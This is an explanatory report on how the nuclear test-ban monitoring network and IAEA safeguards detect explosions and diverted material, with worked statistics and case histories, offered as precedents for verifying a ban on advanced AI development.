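# Nuclear test-ban and safeguards monitoring as precedents for enforcing bans on AI development

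## How does the test-ban network detect nuclear explosions, and how well has it worked?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. A preparatory body in Vienna, the CTBTO, has still built most of the sensor network that the treaty requires and runs it provisionally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the other large nuclear monitoring system, known as safeguards, in which inspectors check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons.

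Anyone who proposes an international ban on developing the most advanced AI faces the problem of verification, which means gathering evidence on whether the parties are keeping the agreement and judging that evidence. The test-ban and safeguards organisations have worked on this problem for decades. The test-ban network is the simpler precedent because it works without access to suspected sites and its instruments have to recognise only one kind of event. North Korea's six nuclear tests since 2006 have provided opportunities to try those instruments on real explosions.

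### The stations

The treaty prescribes an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 337 facilities, made up of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The largest group is seismic, with 50 primary stations that send data continuously to the data centre in Vienna and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. Another 11 stations record sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear. The remaining 80 collect radioactive particles on air filters, and the plan is for half of them to measure radioactive noble gases as well.

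An explosion in the air or the sea produces sound and fallout that travel far. When the explosion is underground, rock traps most of the debris, and seismic stations do nearly all of the detecting. But seismic waves cannot show whether the energy came from a nuclear device or a very large amount of chemical explosive. According to the CTBTO (2013), radionuclide measurement is the only one of its four technologies that can give clear evidence of a nuclear explosion.

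Many of the primary seismic stations are arrays, with 9 to 25 instruments spread over several square kilometres in place of one. Adding up their records, with small time shifts to allow for the wave's passage across the array, strengthens a real signal while random noise partly cancels. Gaebler and Ceranna (2021), in *Performance of the International Monitoring System Seismic Network*, put the gain into a formula. The smallest ground motion that a station can pick out is

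D = S × V / √N

where V is the background noise at the site, S is the factor by which a signal must exceed that noise (they take 3) and N is the number of sensors. An array of 25 can therefore pick out a signal one fifth as strong as a single instrument would need at the same site. On the logarithmic magnitude scale that is a gain of 0.7.

### From signal to location

At each station, a computer compares the energy of recent ground motion with the average over a longer period and logs a detection when the ratio jumps. If the station has an array of sensors, the differences in arrival time between them also give the wave's direction and apparent speed. A station with a single instrument estimates these less precisely from ground motion along three axes.

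The CTBTO's data centre must next work out which detections at different stations came from the same event. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (Bobrov, Kitov and Zerbo, 2011) describes how it does this. Software divides the globe into a grid of cells. For each cell, it treats a detection at the nearest station as coming from an event in that cell, calculates when and from what direction the waves would reach the other stations, and looks for detections that match. If enough match, it computes a location, tests the detections against it, and repeats until the result stops changing or the attempt fails.

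The location comes mostly from arrival times. P-waves, the compressional waves that arrive first, travel at about 8 kilometres per second just below the Earth's crust, so the difference between their arrival times at two stations confines the source to a curve on the map. The two arrays nearest to North Korea's test site are about 410 kilometres away in Russia and about 440 kilometres away in South Korea. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, found that the gap between the two arrivals stayed between 5.2 and 5.5 seconds for all five tests that both arrays recorded. That is enough to exclude mines along the line between the stations, but a source to the east or west of the site would give the same gap. More stations remove the ambiguity, and the data centre requires at least three primary stations before an event can enter its official list,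 the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

Analysts check the software's list by hand before that bulletin appears. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) gives the timeline for North Korea's test. Member states received the first automatic solution, based on 36 seismic stations, about an hour after the explosion. Better automatic solutions followed within four and six hours. The analysts issued their solution two days later, with detections at 41 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, and raised the estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1.

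### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Nearly everything the network records is natural. The data centre registers more than a hundred seismic events on an ordinary day, and over 13,000 earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 4.0, according to Gaebler and Ceranna.

Depth rules out some events, because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down, but the filter is coarse. As of September 2011, about 250,000 of the more than 335,000 events in the archive that Bobrov and colleagues examined were less than 50 kilometres deep. Location also helps, because an event beneath deep water is unlikely to be a bomb if the hydroacoustic stations recorded no matching signal.

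For the rest, seismologists compare the waves that explosions and earthquakes produce. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock in a fraction of a second and puts much of its energy into P-waves. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, over a much larger surface and a longer time, and it generates strong shear waves (S-waves) and long, slow surface waves. Analysts therefore compare an event's body-wave magnitude (mb), measured from the P-wave, with its surface-wave magnitude (Ms), measured from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. An explosion has a markedly smaller Ms than an earthquake with the same mb. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) illustrates the difference with two events in Nevada, the Kearsarge nuclear explosion and an earthquake at nearby Yucca Mountain. Their local magnitudes were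 almost equal, at 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface wave was about ten times larger.

This comparison stops working at about the size of explosion a cheat would choose. Surface waves from small events sink into the background noise, and the conventional Ms is usable only above roughly mb 4.0 to 4.5. North Korea's first test, at mb 4.08, produced no surface waves that the network could measure. For events too small for Ms, analysts compare the strength of P-waves and S-waves at high frequencies, which requires stations within several hundred kilometres, or a little over a thousand. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, tried this P/S ratio on all six North Korean tests and six small aftershocks. Above 4 hertz, the ratios for the two groups differed so much that Kitov and Rozhkov judged the probability of confusing them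 negligible. They also warned against applying the result to ordinary earthquakes in the same area, which a monitor would more often have to distinguish from explosions.

### Xenon and the weather

To prove that an explosion was nuclear, the network depends on gas. Noble gases hardly react with anything, so they can seep up through cracked rock that holds back other fission products. The stations look for four forms of xenon. De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, gives their half-lives: 9.14 hours for xenon-135, 2.19 days for xenon-133m, 5.24 days for xenon-133 and 11.84 days for xenon-131m. (The "m" marks a nucleus in a long-lived excited state.)

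De Geer describes the type of xenon analyser that South Korea runs near its northern border and that the CTBTO has at Takasaki in Japan. It draws air through activated charcoal for 12 hours, spends about seven hours reducing the sample to about one cubic centimetre of xenon, and then counts decays for another 11 hours. It can detect as little as about 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or about one decay every hour and a half in each cubic metre.

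The four forms decay at different rates, so their proportions indicate the gas's age. In a sample that reaches a station 55 days after an explosion, about one part in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 is left, compared with one part in 25 of the xenon-131m, ignoring what decaying iodine adds. The xenon-135 is long gone. A high share of xenon-131m therefore suggests old gas. If the gas is fresh, the proportions can also help distinguish a bomb from a reactor. By De Geer's calculations, the activity of xenon-135 is 0.3 to 0.5 times that of xenon-133 in a power reactor, and the ratio is far higher just after an explosion. This difference shrinks the longer the gas stays underground, and reactors release xenon all the time.

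To find where the gas came from, analysts use atmospheric transport modelling, which traces the sampled air backwards in three dimensions using recorded weather data. This gives a map of regions where a release at a given time could have produced the measurement. The mapped area is broad, but it becomes persuasive evidence when it contains a location already estimated from seismic data.

### Yield, decoupling and the smallest detectable test

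How small an explosion can the network catch? The answer starts with the relation between magnitude and yield. For a well-coupled explosion in hard rock, meaning one that a device sets off in close contact with the rock, seismologists commonly use

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

with the yield Y in kilotons of TNT. One kiloton gives 4.45, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. Ten kilotons give 5.2.

The constants depend on the test site. The National Research Council gives 4.45 + 0.77 log₁₀(Y) for the former Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan and 3.87 + 0.86 log₁₀(Y) for Nevada, where the upper mantle absorbs more of the wave. Measured from far away, a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada therefore has the same magnitude as an explosion of about a sixth of a kiloton in hard rock at the Kazakh site.

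A tester can also deliberately weaken the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so the pressure on the rock stays low and far less energy leaves as seismic waves. The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome, where an explosion named Salmon had left a 17-metre cavity. A second, smaller explosion in that cavity, Sterling, produced signals about 72 times weaker than an explosion of the same yield would have produced without the cavity. A later test in volcanic rock weakened the signal by a similar factor.

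A decoupled shot is usually treated as a coupled one with a seventieth of the yield. For one kiloton, log₁₀(1/70) is −1.85, so the magnitude is 4.45 − 0.75 × 1.85, or about 3.1. The straight-line formula is least reliable for such small yields. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, equate magnitude 3 with a coupled explosion of about 50 tonnes or a fully decoupled one of a few kilotons. The formula would give 12 tonnes and 0.8 kilotons. Yield estimates for events of this size are normally uncertain by a factor of four.

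Gaebler and Ceranna used the background noise at each station in 2013 to calculate the smallest events the seismic network can detect, requiring detection by three stations. With the primary network and the land and island seismometers of the hydroacoustic network, the global average threshold was mb 4.0. It was 3.9 in the northern hemisphere and 4.2 in the southern, where stations are sparser, and rose to 4.6 in parts of the South Atlantic and Antarctica. Adding the auxiliary stations lowered the average by only 0.1, but lowered the threshold to 3.2 in places such as Kazakhstan, the Middle East and the western United States. Gaebler and Ceranna call their estimates conservative, and an earlier study by Kværna and Ringdal estimated thresholds of 3.7 or lower everywhere and 3.0 in parts of Europe, Central Asia and North America. The hard-rock formula converts these thresholds into explosive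 yields.

| Area and stations | Threshold (mb) | Coupled yield | Fully decoupled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average, primary network | 4.0 | 250 tonnes | 18 kilotons |
| Europe and North America, primary network | 3.6–3.8 | 70–140 tonnes | 5–10 kilotons |
| Best areas with auxiliary stations | 3.2 | 20 tonnes | 1.5 kilotons |
| Best areas, Kværna and Ringdal | 3.0 | 12 tonnes | 0.8 kilotons |

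Evasion is harder than the last column suggests. The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, and Richards and Kim estimate that a few kilotons would need more than 100,000 cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere almost 60 metres across. The evader would have to dig it at great depth, hide the excavated rock from satellites, and keep the explosion's xenon from escaping. After weighing these difficulties, a US National Academies committee concluded in a 2012 report on the treaty's technical issues that a state in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America that wanted to keep its risk of detection to 10 percent would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full decoupling. The committee took into account the many seismic stations outside the IMS whose data anyone can use.

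The seismic network performs better than the table indicates, for two reasons. First, it has redundant stations. When Gaebler and Ceranna removed half of the primary stations at random, the average threshold rose by only about 0.2 magnitude units. Second, if a station has recorded an earlier event at the same spot, software can compare the old waveform with new data and find matching signals that noise would otherwise hide. Bobrov and colleagues cite studies in which this method, called waveform cross-correlation, lowered the threshold by about one magnitude unit, or a factor of ten in amplitude. The gain fades when the new event is more than 50 to 100 kilometres from the old one, so the method helps most at known test sites and least when a state prepares a new site in an area with little earlier seismic activity.

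The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but those with yields of a few tonnes of TNT equivalent are mostly undetectable from a distance.

### North Korea's six tests

The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. The magnitudes and location areas below are the data centre's figures, as listed by Kitov and colleagues, and the yields are calculated with the hard-rock formula.

| Date | mb | Location area (km²) | Yield from the formula (kilotons) | Xenon at IMS stations |
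|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | 880 | 0.3 | Xenon-133 in Canada after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 265 | 1.2 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 180 | 4 | Xenon-131m and xenon-133 in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.81 | 193 | 3 | None confirmed |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 153 | 7 | None confirmed |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 109 | 145 | None |

The yields are the least certain figures in the table. De Geer cites seismic estimates of about 0.9 kilotons for the 2006 test and 4.6 for the 2009 test, three to four times what the formula gives. Published estimates for the 2017 test mostly fall between 100 and 300 kilotons. Depth of burial and local geology account for much of the disagreement. This uncertainty matters little for compliance because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any yield.

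The network's estimates of where the tests took place improved steadily, partly because the explosions were larger and partly because more stations were operating. By the CTBTO's count, 22 of its stations detected the first test, 61 the second and 96 the third. Even in 2006, when the explosion was small and the network half-built, the CTBTO could narrow the location to an area well within the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres for an inspection.

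The radionuclide record is patchier. North Korea's small and probably shallow explosion in 2006 leaked xenon-133 that reached Yellowknife in northern Canada. The stations found nothing after the larger 2009 test, although the network around North Korea was considerably denser by then. The CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event* reports that scientists at a conference inferred from the absence of a signal that less than a thousandth of the gas had escaped. Nobody outside North Korea knows why. De Geer finds the low leakage unsurprising because seismic studies put the second device at a depth of about 550 metres, compared with 200 for the first, and the North Koreans could learn from the 2006 leak.

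That left room for the theory that the test was a bluff using conventional explosives. At the same conference, Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, argued that a signal of that size would have required several thousand tons of chemical explosive detonating at once, and that nobody could have moved that much into a mountain unnoticed. His argument is good, but it rests on logistics, and the network had no physical proof that the explosion was nuclear.

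The network's radionuclide stations found no trace of the February 2013 test for eight weeks. Then, in April, the station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-131m and xenon-133 in proportions consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia picked up lower levels. Tracing the air's path backwards showed that the test site was a possible source, but the CTBTO said at the time that it had not yet ruled out reactors. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2014) concluded that the gas probably came from the test, escaping about seven weeks after the explosion and in more than one release. If the site had stayed sealed for another couple of months, radioactive decay would have removed most of the evidence.

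The stations detected no xenon from North Korea's largest test, in 2017. Eight and a half minutes after the explosion, the CTBTO recorded a second event, about two magnitude units smaller, which it later described as consistent with the collapse of the underground cavity. The stations detected no xenon from that event either. The network has therefore detected all six of North Korea's announced tests by their seismic signals, but has found xenon that it could tie to a test after only two of them.

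### What an inspection could settle

If monitoring data don't prove that a nuclear explosion took place, the treaty provides for an on-site inspection. A team of up to 40 people would search the suspected area using methods that don't work from abroad. For the opening phase, which lasts at most 25 days after the inspection is approved, the CTBTO lists overflights, photography and infrared imaging, gamma-ray surveys, environmental samples and portable seismometers that record aftershocks.

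Aftershocks alone could reveal a test site. In data from the two nearest arrays, Kitov and colleagues found three aftershocks that followed the 2013 test after 467 days, and the sequence from the two largest tests was still continuing in 2021. Most of the aftershocks were too weak for any but the closest stations to detect, and instruments on the mountain would have recorded many more.

Radioactive gas is also far more abundant at the source. The CTBTO expects xenon-133 to remain detectable in soil above an explosion for up to 150 days. Inspectors could also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock, and which the IMS stations do not measure. Such findings would have left little doubt that the 2009 test was nuclear. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, and so far teams have only practised, for example at the former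 Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in 2008.

### Disputed events

Three further cases show how the system copes when there is no announcement to confirm.

On 16 August 1997 a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The nearest IMS array was out of operation, but a prototype of the data centre still located the event automatically within about an hour. Every reasonable version of the calculation put it under the Kara Sea, where the water is about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim then used data from a Finnish station outside the network that had also recorded a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The P/S ratio looked like an earthquake's, and there was also an aftershock. The delay between P-waves and S-waves was eight seconds longer than for the 1990 explosion, so the source had to be farther from the station than the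 test site was. A later study, *Comparison of Location Procedures*, put the source's depth at about 10 to 30 kilometres.

The US government took much longer to reach the same view. At the end of August, US officials spoke of "explosive characteristics", and newspapers had by then reported the suspicion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* recounts that more than two months passed before the government ruled out a nuclear test, and that even then the CIA would not say whether the event was an earthquake. The data were good enough within days, but the government had no place where seismologists could settle the question and tell policy-makers. Richards and Kim complained that the Pentagon withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present the evidence at a research meeting.

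In the second case, from May 2010, monitoring stations detected radioactivity but no seismic signal. On 13 May the South Korean station near the border measured xenon-135 at four times the activity of xenon-133. Calculating backwards, De Geer concluded that the ratio must have been about a hundred times higher a few days earlier, far above anything in a power reactor. Filters on the Japanese island of Okinawa then caught barium-140, which, as Wright, a researcher in Canberra, notes in the same journal, no IMS station had ever detected. The barium was stronger evidence because it forms when xenon-140 decays, and xenon-140 has a half-life of only 13.6 seconds. The gas must therefore have escaped almost at once, while iodine and other fission products stayed behind. An underground explosion can do that, and De Geer could think of no reactor accident that would. He dated the event to 10 or 11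 May from the proportion of barium to its decay product lanthanum. He did not think the lack of a seismic signal ruled out an explosion, because a coupled explosion of up to about 50 tonnes might go unnoticed outside the country.

In 2015 the Chinese seismologists Zhang and Wen found a tremor of magnitude 1.5 near the test site on 12 May 2010 and identified it as a nuclear explosion. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that the tremor came later than De Geer's estimate, and more than seven hours after the first report of North Korea's claim of success with nuclear fusion, which De Geer had used as supporting evidence. Satellite images were inconclusive. Richards and colleagues then re-examined the tremor with data from a temporary network of stations in China and found that its P/S ratio resembled an earthquake's, as the Seismological Society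 of America reported in *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake* (2016). Kitov and colleagues searched the records from 2009 to 2016 for anything resembling the known aftershocks and found no event near the site in 2010, although their method may have missed one this small.

The tremor was therefore probably natural, but the barium remains unexplained. Richards said an inspection would be the way to resolve such a conflict, but no treaty was in force under which to request one.

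In the most recent dispute, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its activities. China rejected the accusation. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, responded that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. He said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes and above.

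Later in February another US official put the event's magnitude at 2.75, based on data from a station in Kazakhstan some 700 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. The CTBTO then confirmed that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the level the network is designed for, and the organisation said it could not confidently judge the cause from these data alone.

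Under the hard-rock formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes if the explosion was coupled, and to just under 400 tonnes if it was decoupled by a factor of 70. The signal is therefore consistent with the accusation, but a mining blast or a small earthquake could produce the same magnitude. A detection at one station does not meet the data centre's three-station rule, and no xenon detection has been reported. The United States may hold intelligence that it has not published. The public evidence neither proves nor refutes the accusation, as one would expect if there was a decoupled explosion of a few hundred tonnes.

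### The treaty's legal status

The treaty enters into force only when all 44 states it names have ratified it. In 2009 nine of them had not: China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which brought the number back to nine. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed the treaty either. Support is otherwise broad, with 187 signatures and 178 ratifications by 2025.

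Russia said it revoked its ratification to match the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running and would not test unless the United States tested first.

That condition drew more attention in the autumn of 2025. On 30 October President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later the US energy secretary said the planned tests would involve weapon components but no nuclear explosion. On 5 November President Putin told Russian officials to draft proposals for possible preparations for nuclear tests. The US accusation against China followed three months later. The United States could not demand an inspection at Lop Nur because neither country had ratified the treaty that would provide for one.

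## How do IAEA safeguards detect diverted nuclear material?

The IAEA routinely carries out on-site inspections, which the test-ban organisation can so far only rehearse. Its inspectors visit enrichment plants, reactors and fuel stores, compare the operators' records with the material they find, and install seals and cameras. Their right to do this comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) open selected facilities voluntarily. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on specified items.

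The standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153, aims for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US research group). The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Inspectors can therefore raise the alarm if material is missing and the state cannot explain where it went, even if they haven't found a site where weapons are being made.

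### How much, and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It includes material that would be lost in processing, so it is larger than the amount in a finished weapon. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into metal bomb components. In estimating this conversion time, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. For uranium, both the quantity and the time depend on how far enrichment has raised the share of the isotope uranium-235 above its natural 0.7 percent.

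| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other fresh compounds | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
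| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The last column gives the IAEA's traditional goals for a sudden diversion. If a state removes separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium a little at a time, the goal is one year from the start, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

The IAEA's detection goals leave a comfortable margin for ordinary reactor fuel. At 4 percent enrichment, a state would have to divert almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium to obtain 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and would then have to enrich it further. But a well-prepared state could turn separated plutonium into metal weapon components in one to three weeks, which is less than the one-month goal for detecting its diversion.

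### The material balance

The core of safeguards is an audit. Plant operators keep the books, the state sends reports based on them to Vienna, and inspectors check both against the material itself. Operators divide each plant into areas for which they can measure everything that enters and leaves. About once a year they also measure everything on hand. The material unaccounted for (MUF) between two such stocktakings is

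MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the stock that should be present, and the last is the stock the operator measured. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium chemically from spent fuel, opens the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,850. It should then have 450 kilograms. If the operator measures only 410, the MUF is 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities.

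Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in a reactor or a fuel store, so the expected material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, and any MUF would call for an investigation. A reprocessing plant handles its plutonium as liquids and powders, and the IAEA expects the books and the measurements to disagree. Powder sticks in the cracks and pores of equipment, scrap and waste are hard to measure, and staff make mistakes. Kuperman and colleagues point out that some of these residues can build up for years, until someone dismantles and cleans the equipment. The MUF can also be negative, when an operator finds more material than expected.

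Repeating a measurement reduces random errors, which vary each time, but not systematic ones, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly high. The IAEA combines both kinds of error into a standard deviation for the whole balance, σ (sigma), which describes how much the MUF would typically differ from zero if nothing were missing. It expects σ to be about 0.2 percent of the material at an enrichment plant, 0.5 percent at a plant making plutonium fuel and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. In a waste store it can be 25 percent.

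For the plant in the example, the standard deviation is 1 percent of 8,000 kilograms, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A MUF of 40 kilograms is half a standard deviation and would be unremarkable.

### False alarms and missed diversions

Inspectors have to decide how large the material unaccounted for (MUF) must be before they treat it as a possible diversion. Lowering the threshold catches more diversions but produces more false alarms. If errors are normally distributed, they alone will push the MUF above 1.645 standard deviations (σ) in 5 percent of balances. With a σ of 80 kilograms, a 5 percent false-alarm rate therefore means a threshold of 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms.

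A diversion of exactly that size would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ:

detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. The table also shows the chance of an alarm for smaller losses. A second column uses a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which the IAEA's glossary lists as typical.

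| Plutonium missing | Significant quantities | Chance of alarm, threshold 132 kg | Chance of alarm, threshold 186 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% | 3% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% | 83% |

The annual balance is therefore almost useless for detecting the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium from a plant of this size. Such a theft would raise the chance of an alarm that year from 5% to only 6%. Kuperman and colleagues reach nearly the same result for a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. They estimate that the balance can reliably detect only losses of at least 246 kilograms of plutonium.

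The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA acknowledged that it couldn't meet this standard and adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. They regard that as lowering the standard to fit the instruments. But accepting more false alarms would not have been a good alternative, because each one interrupts production. Kuperman and colleagues also warn that operators who face too many alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

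To detect a diversion of 8 kilograms with the same reliability, σ would have to fall to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 percent of the annual flow. The expected uncertainty of 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing dates from the 1970s and still appears in the 2022 glossary. It is a benchmark for normal operation, so a modern plant may do better, but it is very unlikely to do 33 times better. With an uncertainty of 1 percent, a smaller plant that handled 240 kilograms of plutonium a year could meet the goal.

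### More frequent balances

The usual reply to this calculation is that inspectors need not wait a year. If the plant spreads its 8 tonnes evenly over 52 weeks, about 154 kilograms pass through each week. At one percent of that, σ is about 1.5 kilograms and 3.3σ is about 5 kilograms, which is less than one significant quantity.

Weekly testing also creates more chances for false alarms. If each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the plant would have two or three a year. Keeping the chance of any false alarm all year to 5 percent requires a weekly rate of about 0.1 percent, which raises the detectable loss to 7.3 kilograms, still just under the 8-kilogram goal. This calculation leaves out errors in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the start and end of each week.

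Those errors are a serious practical obstacle. Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT, showed in 1990 that weekly stocktakings could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues note that a large plant needs about a week to clean out its equipment, measure the contents and sort out discrepancies, which would leave no time for processing material. Near-real-time accountancy avoids shutting down the plant because the operator measures material while it is moving through the equipment. The operator estimates what instruments cannot measure directly and gives the IAEA the figures with their uncertainties. How well this works depends on how accurate the measurements and estimates are.

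Frequent balances help less when material is removed slowly. Eight kilograms over a year is about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly σ. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, and if all the errors were random they would partly cancel. The σ for the year would then be 1.5 × √52, or about 11 kilograms, and the detectable loss about 37 kilograms. If all the errors were systematic, the detectable loss would be the original 80 kilograms, no better than with a single yearly balance. The figure for a real plant lies somewhere between these two. Even if all the errors were random, the material balance alone could not reliably reveal the slow removal of four bombs' worth of plutonium.

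### Falsified books and random samples

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator's records are honest. A state that removes material and records the lower stock has to hope that inspectors will attribute the loss to measurement error. It can instead keep reporting the missing material as present, so that the MUF stays close to zero however much is gone. To detect this, inspectors have to measure the material themselves and compare their results with the operator's.

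Operators can also hide diversion by overstating how much plutonium they discard as waste. Plutonium recorded as waste no longer appears in the material unaccounted for (MUF), and instruments measure waste less accurately than any other material. Kuperman and colleagues describe new neutron counters that were expected to measure waste drums more precisely but performed poorly on the contaminated, uneven mixtures usually found in them.

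Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store holds N containers, of which d are empty or contain something else, and an inspector checks n of them. Each false container escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

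n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The inspector doesn't know d, but can calculate the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. The table shows this approach for a store of 1,000 plutonium containers, at the three detection probabilities the IAEA commonly uses.

| Plutonium per container | Containers a state must empty | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 20% |
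|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 8 | 251 | 83 | 28 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 684 | 293 | 106 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 900 | 500 | 200 |

Sampling saves inspectors a lot of work when a state would have to tamper with many items to get enough material for a bomb, but very little when one item is enough. The required sample also grows in proportion to the stock. With 2,000 one-kilogram containers, an inspector would need to check about 500 to have a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion. The formula applies to any stock of countable items, including AI chips.

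Repeated inspections raise the probability of detection. If one visit has a 20 percent chance of finding a shortage, four visits with a fresh random sample each time have a 59 percent chance of finding one that persists throughout.

The table assumes that every check is reliable and that the state completely empties each container it takes from. If the state instead took 100 grams from each of 80 containers, an inspector would need to open only 29 to have a 90 percent chance of picking one of them, but would also need an instrument accurate enough to detect that a tenth of the contents was missing. The IAEA therefore divides a sample among several methods. Inspectors may test many items with a quick radiation measurement that reveals an empty container, and send material from a few to a laboratory that can detect small shortfalls.

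A state with several similar plants could also hide a diversion by borrowing material from one plant to fill the gaps in another during an inspection. To counter this, inspectors can visit the plants simultaneously. At fuel factories, they can also combine random, short-notice inspections with what the IAEA calls mailbox declarations. The operator sends production and shipment data to a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases daily, before knowing whether an inspector will come, so it cannot later adjust the figures to match the material at the plant.

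### Seals, cameras and sensors

Inspectors seal containers after measuring the material inside so that they do not have to measure it again on every visit. The seal preserves continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been and whether anyone could have touched it. The simplest seals are single-use devices with a unique number and distinctive surface markings, attached to a wire or fibre-optic loop. Electronic seals monitor the loop continuously and log every opening. Someone could bypass an intact seal by cutting through the container wall or tampering with the attachment, so inspectors also look for signs of both.

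A broken seal doesn't prove diversion, because staff may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors measure the contents again to determine whether any material is missing. If remeasurement would be very difficult, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that the record continues if one fails.

Cameras and radiation sensors monitor nuclear material as it moves. Detectors near a reactor core can count fuel bundles as they leave it. At research reactors, the IAEA can calculate the reactor's power from the temperature and flow of the cooling water, which can reveal whether the operator has irradiated undeclared uranium to make plutonium. These systems run for long periods without an inspector present, so they need protection against physical tampering and false data. The IAEA authenticates their signals to confirm that they come from the right instrument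 and that nobody has altered them. With the state's agreement, the instruments can send data directly to Vienna, as they did from 165 facilities in 2023, according to the IAEA.

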